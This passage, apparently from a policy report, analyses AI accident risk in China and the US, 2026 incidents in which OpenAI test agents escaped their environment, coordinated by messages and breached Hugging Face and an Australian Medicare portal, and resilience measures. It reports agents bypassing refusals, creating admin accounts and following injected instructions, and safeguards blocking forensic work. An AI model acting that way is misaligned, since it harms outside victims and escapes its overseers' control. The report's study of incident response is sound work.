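Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. The gap persisted in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which reported 83% for China and 39% for the United States. The index also reported 80% for Indonesia and 77% for Thailand, though neither country is usually proposed as a likely origin of an AI catastrophe.

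Kelley herself told Webster that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous. She is more concerned about its causes, including censorship and a loose attitude to safety. Optimism is therefore partly a result of the other premises, and counting it separately overstates the case. People may also be optimistic because AI products have served them well. American pessimism did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Public opinion restrains a developer only if voters or customers can penalize it for carelessness.

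#### Safety work in China

In 2023 Drexel and Kelley doubted that the Chinese experts who warned about AI had much influence, but those experts have since become more prominent. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described a significant shift over two years in how Chinese researchers and officials discussed AI safety. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. A new body, CnAISDA, represents China in international discussions of AI safety and advises the government. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that CnAISDA is more of a coalition of existing institutions than an agency with its own powers, and that its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

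Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, has tracked these changes in its reports on the state of AI safety in China. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of that year than in the previous three years combined, and that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier model safety had more than doubled in a year. Papers and standards show growing attention, but a company can ignore both when a launch date approaches. Concordia works to bring Chinese and foreign experts together, so it has a reason to emphasise progress.

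Tests of the models themselves are less encouraging. Remler reports that in US government tests in 2025, agents built on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The testers had planted these instructions in material the agents read while doing a task. This is direct evidence of weaker protection at one company, but the ratio alone doesn't show how large the danger is. If the American rate were 0.5%, the DeepSeek rate would be 6%, and if it were 5%, the DeepSeek rate would be 60%. Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how they compare with American ones.

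Drexel and Kelley feared accidents made worse by incompetence and secrecy, whereas he mostly fears that the Chinese state will deliberately use AI for cyberattacks, espionage and influence, and that other countries will come to depend on Chinese models. His evidence could all be correct without an accidental catastrophe in China being any more likely.

#### What the missing incidents can tell us

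The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 involved American developers. How strongly this counts against the claim about China depends on how often Chinese incidents become public. Suppose Chinese developers had either four comparable incidents this year or none, and that these two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that outsiders have heard of no such incidents, and that each incident has the same independent chance of becoming public.

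| Chance that each incident becomes public | Chance that all four stay hidden | Chance that the four happened, given that outsiders heard of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 45% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 25% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |

If China hides nine incidents in ten, the absence of reports lowers the chance that it has had four incidents only from 50% to 40%. If it hides half of them, four hidden incidents become very unlikely. Nobody knows the real rate, but it probably depends on who is harmed, because Chinese censors can hide an accident inside China much more easily than one abroad. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A foreign victim of a Chinese agent could also announce an attack, just as Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl, but the victim might never discover whose agent it was.

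The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Remler complains that the most rigorous research has focused almost entirely on American models, so Chinese ones have had less outside scrutiny. But American companies had the models most capable of breaking into real networks, which is a good reason to think they really did have more incidents of this type. So although the 2026 record gives no reason to believe that American developers are safe, it is only weak evidence that Chinese developers are safer. Drexel and Kelley had themselves warned that the United States faced a high risk of damaging failures because it led in new capabilities.

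Of the four premises, censorship is well supported, and haste is credible but not unique to China. The record on handling crises is mixed, and optimism adds little to the argument. Together, the premises make a fair case that an AI accident in China would grow larger before anyone outside the country heard about it. They don't establish that a catastrophe is more likely to begin there than in the United States, where companies are building more capable models under similar pressure.

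The claim that China is reckless can also affect the race, because an American executive who believes it has one more reason not to pause. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) names Drexel and Kelley's article among several works used to justify rapid American adoption of AI, and argues that the idea of an arms race with China has become an excuse to abandon established safety standards. That is a little unfair to the article, which recommends that American companies and the government strengthen their own safety efforts. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, observes that AI companies choose safety benchmarks that suit them and suggest that the real risks lie with their competitors. Governments, including China's, can do the same.

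The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a visit to China that spring to discuss the loss of control over AI systems with Chinese counterparts. In September the American government announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Such a channel could alert other countries days before they would detect the damage themselves, as they had to after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It will work only if the first people to notice a problem, in a company or a provincial office, are willing to report it to someone who can use the channel.

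## How responses worked in the AI incidents of 2026 and in crisis exercises

AI agents broke into several outside organisations in 2026. The incidents tested, on a small scale, how quickly people notice such a break-in, warn the victims, contain it and repair the damage. The fullest records concern the July attack on Hugging Face and the June breach of an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI's agents carried out both while the company was training or testing models. Most of the activity came from experimental models that the company didn't intend to release and that had fewer safeguards than its public models. In both cases the agents did the damage while trying to finish a task.

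### Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet on 8 July, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code in the live service that supplies Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff had detected it "earlier this week" and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose system it was.

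OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted its staff to unusual activity inside their network, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials, the digital keys to its accounts, among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore identified its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and told the public on 21 July.

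There had been earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May an internal team noticed them leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test of the models' hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. That mistake is easy to understand, because responders would expect to see hacking during such a test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software store, and responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the store down on 5 July and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day.

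Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier messages as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Some staff knew about the messages, but incident response leaders did not yet understand their importance. Chernobyl's operators had a similar problem with the Leningrad accident.

Containment began quickly once OpenAI understood what had happened. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, closed the places where the models exchanged messages and blocked the test from running. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every job using that family of models. It then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. A government that orders a developer to switch off a model should expect the same difficulty, because the developer may not immediately know everywhere the model is running.

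Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion, but when its staff first turned to frontier models for help, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malicious code. The staff switched to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A small hospital would not have the staff and computers to find a substitute within days, as Hugging Face did.

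Most of what is known about the response comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page outside analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and everything the company did after its agents had finished. OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes details that embarrass the company, and Hugging Face's announcement independently establishes one of the main dates.

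### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach began when an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It searched a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the refusal, ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that it had reached patients' records.

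The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, and OpenAI's warning arrived just under 83 days later, at 2:42 am on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports 84 days, which is the count from 18 June, the date in the United States when the agent got in.

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 of those days. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

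Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had written to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't open the email until a daily check nearly 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Its staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. At 5:26 pm they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and at 6 pm they took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

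Four weeks of checking delayed OpenAI's first notice, which was still wrong on one point. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and an official briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later public statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

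Early official reassurance went wrong in a similar way. When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Four days later, OpenAI said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible. None of this put patients in danger, but in a larger emergency people would rely on such statements to decide what to do.

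#### The parliamentary hearing

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and the company's response "not good enough". He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already said investigators would look at why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

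Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to warn people sooner, even with incomplete information, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. He said it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find any. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

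Earlier warnings could overload the people who have to check them, a problem the hearing mostly did not discuss. Suppose country B receives 100 incomplete notices in a month and each takes five staff-days to check. Its dozen responders would need about 42 working days to get through them, and a serious notice could wait weeks behind trivial ones. A brief warning would be much more useful if it also included what the agent had reached and whether the agent might still have access. The warning would also have to be sent to someone who could act on it, which OpenAI failed to do.

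In June 2024 the national auditor judged Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents only "partly effective" and found the agency poorly prepared to keep working or recover after a major one, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency accepted all ten of the auditor's recommendations. The slow start in September 2026 fits the auditor's findings but is a weak test of them, because the breach interrupted nothing the agency had to keep running.

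In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It also announced plans for a regulator with the power to penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines. The government has kept the full review secret on national security grounds, so outsiders can't check Marles's claim that it shows Australia's cyber agencies are among the best in the world.

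### How long each step took

The table lists the victim and the developer in the Hugging Face attack separately because they found out at different times. It also includes the earlier takeover of OpenAI's internal software store.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store, 26 June | 1 day | Unknown; response leaders had still not grasped the role of the agents' messages on 6 July | Unknown; the store went offline 8 days after the first alert |
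| Hugging Face attack, seen by Hugging Face | About 2 to 4 days | About 1 to 3 days, to the public | Unknown |
| Hugging Face attack, seen by OpenAI | 8 days to the alert, 9 to identifying its agents | Same day, to Hugging Face | First measures the same day; another version of the model shut down 9 days later |
| Medicare portal | 54 days for OpenAI; the government did not detect it | 29 days | Between 5 and 6 days, to taking the portal offline |

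In the Medicare case, about 61% of the time between the break-in and the portal's closure passed before OpenAI noticed, and about 33% passed while it investigated and decided what to say. The Australian government's response took about 6%. If Services Australia had read the warning email and acted on it immediately, the portal would still have closed almost 83 days after the break-in. A government that wants faster warnings therefore has more to gain from better detection, its own or the developer's, than from reading incoming warnings sooner.

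The government's delay could still have mattered a great deal if the agent had been active. OpenAI's agents found a set of Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and were reading files from Hugging Face's live service by the next day, which was less time than Services Australia took to open an email. The Medicare agent had finished its task long before September, so closing the portal fixed a weakness but did not have to stop an attack.

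Hugging Face detected its intruders within days and the Australian government never detected its own, but the cases differ too much to show that companies are better at detection than governments. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, who left many more traces than a single agent looking up a statistic. Hugging Face is also a technology company, while the Medicare portal was an old system that the responsible minister has since asked officials to replace. The *Policy Advisory* from Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework warns agencies that frontier AI raises the risk from old systems.

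The table also leaves out undiscovered incidents. In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Break-ins that it discovers late will have long detection times, and any that it never discovers can't be included in an average. The true average time to detection is therefore probably longer than in these cases.

Some checks worked before any harm was done. In the UK AI Security Institute's test runs in July, a software maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected malicious code. Maintainers can do this without a warning from the developer or knowing who is behind the code, but they need time to read what arrives, and many are volunteers. In October, Australia took down several government websites and urgently patched them after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

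### Exercises and preparedness reviews

Crisis exercises can cover events that haven't happened, because participants respond to an invented emergency. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise (2025), participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a major cyberattack on the United States. They didn't know at first whether a hostile state, some other group or an AI system outside anyone's control was responsible. Much of the discussion was about this question, because the answer changes what a government can usefully do. For example, a government can threaten another state, but a threat would not deter a runaway program, and stopping the program might require that same state's help. The exercise pointed to a need for faster technical analysis of attacks, infrastructure that can keep working during them, and lines of communication set up in advance.

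The Hugging Face attack supports the emphasis on attribution. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, although it had the records, wanted to know and was in contact with the victim. A state that attacked deliberately would give no such help, and an accidental attacker might not know it was responsible. In the first week of a serious attack, leaders may therefore have to choose a response that makes sense whoever is behind it, such as disconnecting the affected networks and switching hospitals to paper records.

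Preparedness reviews use documents and expert judgement rather than a staged crisis. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of emergency: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They found gaps and recommended planning for such cases, much as governments do for terrorism and pandemics.

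That review is now partly out of date. When it appeared, an executive order from President Biden required the developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some newer measures go in the other direction, including the federal plan to add AI to incident response guides and California's requirement that companies report critical safety incidents. But governments still learn about many of these dangers only if a developer notices and reports them, which was the basic weakness that concerned Wasil and colleagues. In Australia, this went badly even though the developer eventually came forward.

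Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe, who concentrate on loss of control, want developers and governments to settle in advance what counts as such an incident, which warning signs should lead someone to raise the alarm, and who takes over when the developer can't contain it alone. The events at OpenAI are a good argument for agreeing on the warning signs. On 27 June its responders had evidence that agents were using an internal system in ways nobody had intended, but no rule required them to stop the test. Such a rule would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, although they might have tried again when the tests resumed, as they did in July.

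In both the incidents and the exercises, much of the trouble lay in passing information between organisations and knowing who had to decide. The main difference was at the beginning of the crisis. Players in an exercise know from the start that something is badly wrong, and the officials they need are at the same table. In the real incidents, people spent most of the time either unaware of the problem or underrating what they knew. OpenAI's staff let a test continue, and Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low impact, which was reasonable on the facts it had. An exercise that opens with the attack already on the news skips the stage that took up about 94% of the time in the Medicare case.

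Neither the incidents nor the exercises show how responses would work during mass harm. When the Medicare portal closed, researchers lost access to some statistics, but no patient went without treatment. The loss of essential services, measured in percentage-point-days, was close to zero, so the incident can't show how deep a serious disruption would be or how long recovery would take. OpenAI also had the money to investigate and a strong reason to cooperate, and there were few enough victims for its staff to contact one at a time. If 10,000 hospitals and banks needed help at once, the same staff would have to choose whom to help first.

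The exercises describe disasters on that scale, but the players only have to decide what they would do. They don't find out whether nurses know how to work on paper when hospitals are ordered to, or whether anyone believes an announcement that savings are safe. The simulated disaster also doesn't endanger a player's parent at home on a ventilator. In an exercise about the Spanish blackout, officials would probably have assumed that ambulance crews could use their old radios.

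## Measures to raise resilience and how far they have been tested

Governments have many measures for raising resilience, but few have been tested against an attack that used AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by where they interrupt the chain of events from an AI model to harm. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Controls on what developers build and whom they supply act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the other three. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less tempting, defence stops it from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider damage.

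The main reason given for adaptation is that controls on developers weaken as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls also block good uses, as when a model refuses a medical student's questions about viruses.

### One attack from start to finish

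Bernardi and colleagues work through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as one of their examples. Most of their suggestions apply to the hypothetical attack on country B.

| Step | What happens in country B | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Criminals aim AI agents at the software that hospitals and banks share | Avoidance: agreements with other countries to prosecute attackers, early detection of intruders |
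| Initial harm | The agents break in and services stop | Defence: AI tools that find and fix flaws first, networks for sharing warnings |
| Wider damage | Patients miss treatment and wages go unpaid | Remedy: backup systems, rehearsed repairs, compensation |

The effects of measures at different steps multiply. Suppose ten groups a year would attack B, each with a 20% chance of success, and each success causes a loss of 900 percentage-point-days. The expected loss is 1,800 a year. If avoidance deters half the groups, defence halves the chance of success and remedy halves the damage, the expected loss falls to an eighth, or 225.

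The real gain would probably be smaller, because avoidance and defence may stop the same people. Suppose five groups are clumsy, with a 10% chance of success, and five are skilled, with a 30% chance. If the threat of prison deters only the clumsy groups, and the new defences would stop only clumsy attacks, the skilled groups succeed as often as before. The expected loss is then 675, three times the first estimate. Remedy still halves the loss, since a hospital's backup works equally well whoever attacked.

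Bernardi and colleagues list measures without claiming that they would work. They want societies to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure the result and then start again. They note that societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have between when people can see that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available.

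She argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, but matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. Within a couple of years, a gaming chip can often do what once took a world-class computing cluster. A government that wants to keep criminals from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, therefore has to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with enough soil. She would rather use the time before an ability becomes widely available to prepare for it.

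Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting an ability earlier or by delaying its open release. Suppose B needs twelve months to rebuild its hospital networks, and attackers get a new hacking ability four months after it first appears. The hospitals go eight months without adequate protection. If tests had predicted the ability three months ahead, and developers had delayed open versions by two months, that gap would have been only three months.

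The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the gap from its index of general ability and now also from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
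|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is an average. It equals 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI says is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is probably longer for hacking. AISI found a gap of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer long attacks and is less confident in that result. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out.

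It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has shrunk. The later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the long end of AISI's new range, but it comes from different tests and a newer model. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

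Four months is enough to rehearse an existing plan or fix a known software flaw, but not to develop most new defences. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and even with extraordinary funding, 326 days passed before Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine. If a new dangerous ability appears every four months and each defence takes a year to develop, a government also has to run three programmes at once.

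### What defenders patched before rivals caught up

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was the largest attempt so far to use a buffer. The model could find software flaws and build working attacks on them. On 7 April 2026 the company gave it to about 50 organisations instead of the public, and in June it added about 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Staged release gives selected defenders access before attackers, but it leaves out all other defenders.

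The head start lasted only about five to six months. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would release the model openly in about two weeks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (2026). By 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had written for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

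Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and some of the buffer may remain. Z.ai's unverified figures give GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Counting back Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's planned release gives a date in late January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

#### Firefox and the volunteers

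The best result came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version with an older model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better methods of steering them and filtering out false alarms, so another organisation might not get the same result just by getting access to the models.

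Most other software did much worse. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but gives no total for how many they fixed. It does give figures for open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75.

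More flaws have since been reported and patched, but the share patched has not improved. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. They had patched 421 by around the end of August, when GLM-5.3 was due, so they patched about three a day between then and November. At that pace, patching the rest would take about four more years.

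That projection is rough, because maintainers will never act on reports that are wrong or trivial, and some fixes go uncounted. Fixes are delayed because outside security firms have to check most of the serious findings, and then a volunteer has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model.

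Outsiders have doubts about the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a fantastic publicity move and complains that Anthropic won't release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 of the dashboard's 421 patched flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered several totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, still considers AI very useful for finding them.

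#### Why a half-finished job helps so little

An attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and the attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding each. The model then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If volunteers fix ten, the chance is still 65%, and they have to fix 18 to bring it down to 19%. Most of the benefit comes from the later fixes, so patching one flaw in eight across many projects may have made attacks only slightly harder. Firefox probably gained much more, because one team worked through hundreds of flaws in the same program.

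Publishing a fix can also help an attacker, because the changed lines of code show where the flaw was. An Epoch AI report published on 29 October found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this risk by sending fixes to users sooner after publishing them, and users could reduce it by installing updates sooner. However, a rushed update can also do damage, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

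Anthropic paid for much of the search for security flaws, but volunteers do most of the work of fixing them in open-source code that banks and governments use for free. Anthropic has agreed to support an open-source foundation's programme that helps maintainers process reports of flaws. Paying more maintainers would probably improve security more now than finding another 10,000 flaws.

### Screening, stockpiles and disease surveillance

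Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, offers only a sketch of several biological defences that a government could build during a buffer. One is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Even if an AI model explains how to make a virus, a person can't make it without the DNA.

Screening has done badly against people who try to evade it. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disclosed in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI can also redesign a toxin so that the sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein might still work. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. This shows that screeners can update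 their tools, but the test was done only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic.

Screening orders costs DNA suppliers money, so those that do it can lose customers to cheaper rivals that don't. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would remove that disadvantage within one country. Buyers could still order from abroad or make short pieces of DNA with a machine in their own laboratory.

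Disease surveillance gives people more time to respond to an outbreak. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days earlier leaves an eighth as many cases to deal with. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any doctor had seen a paralysed patient, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. No case of paralysis followed, although there might have been none anyway. But the scientists were looking for polio, and a vaccine already existed. To detect an engineered virus, they would have to sequence everything in the sample and recognise something new.

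Stockpiles help until factories can catch up. Their most common weakness is that governments stop funding them once the last emergency fades. The United States distributed about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and mostly did not replace them, so hospitals ran short in 2020. Taxpayers pay for stockpiles every year, and in most years the masks expire unused.

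### Manual fallbacks and limits on AI agents

Manual work kept most of Maersk's cargo moving after NotPetya, but a hospital can tolerate less delay than a shipping company. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock computers and demand money. The attacked hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients insured by Medicare, the American public scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Since hospitals generally have some paper procedures, this suggests that having them isn't enough. A health minister would need a comparison of hospitals that rehearse with hospitals that don't, which the study did not make.

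Rehearsals take up hospital staff's time, and their benefit is invisible until something fails. They will cost more as AI takes over more of the work, because someone will have to pay staff to maintain skills they no longer use day to day.

Limits on AI agents are meant to keep failures small. If AI incidents are like fires, as Jackson suggests, these limits are firebreaks, which stop a fire from spreading. If a bank lets an agent make at most 20 payments an hour without approval, and staff notice a fault after two hours, they have at most 40 payments to reverse. Without the limit, they might have tens of thousands. Such limits also restore some of the slack that Perrow found missing from tightly coupled systems. Few companies seem ready to set them well. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

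The incidents at OpenAI are the closest thing to a field test, and the limits failed in both July and September. A limit is much weaker when the agent can access the software that enforces it. The bank's limit would be more reliable if it were enforced by a separate payment system where the agent had no administrator access.

A badly designed limit can also make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced an automatic halt to share trading, which stopped the market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the halt took effect, and regulators suspended the system after four days. Limits on agents mostly burden the companies that use them, because waiting for approval takes away some of the speed they bought the agents for. Competitive pressure gives companies a reason to loosen these limits, just as it gives them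 a reason to shorten safety tests.

### Incident reporting and public preparedness

Reporting accidents and near misses helps other organisations avoid them. In 1974 an American airliner flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly escaped, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The United States then created a confidential system in which pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Flying has become far safer since, though better aircraft and training must account for much of the improvement.

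Laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches give a cleaner test, because American states adopted them at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared the states and found that these laws reduced identity theft resulting from breaches by about 6%. The gain was modest, but the laws only warned victims. A law that also helped other companies fix the same weakness might do more.

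A company that reports an incident risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Few companies will therefore report promptly unless the law requires it or protects them when they do. Governments also need staff to read the reports, as the unopened email about the Medicare portal showed.

Public preparedness means that households can manage for a few days and know what to do, which frees responders to help people who can't wait. In Kamaishi, Japan, schools had drilled children to run uphill without waiting for instructions, and nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 pupils survived the 2011 tsunami. But the hills were close by, and people chose this case because it went well. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Eisenman and colleagues (2009) found that small group discussions led low-income Latino residents to prepare more than mailed leaflets did. The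 trial counted preparations such as stored water, but no disaster tested them.

Families mostly pay for their own supplies, so the poorest are the least likely to have any. Some preparations for AI are nearly free, such as checking an alarming official message against a second source before acting on it. Jackson, who draws on civil defence and the terrorism-preparedness campaigns that followed September 2001, thinks individuals and local governments can contribute alongside national AI policy. Nobody has yet shown that a preparedness campaign works against forged messages in a real emergency.

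### How much weight resilience can bear

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They think this leaves time to notice and correct failures. They argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whether or not AI wrote it, while a model used to write a polite request for payment lacks the context to identify the request as fraudulent.

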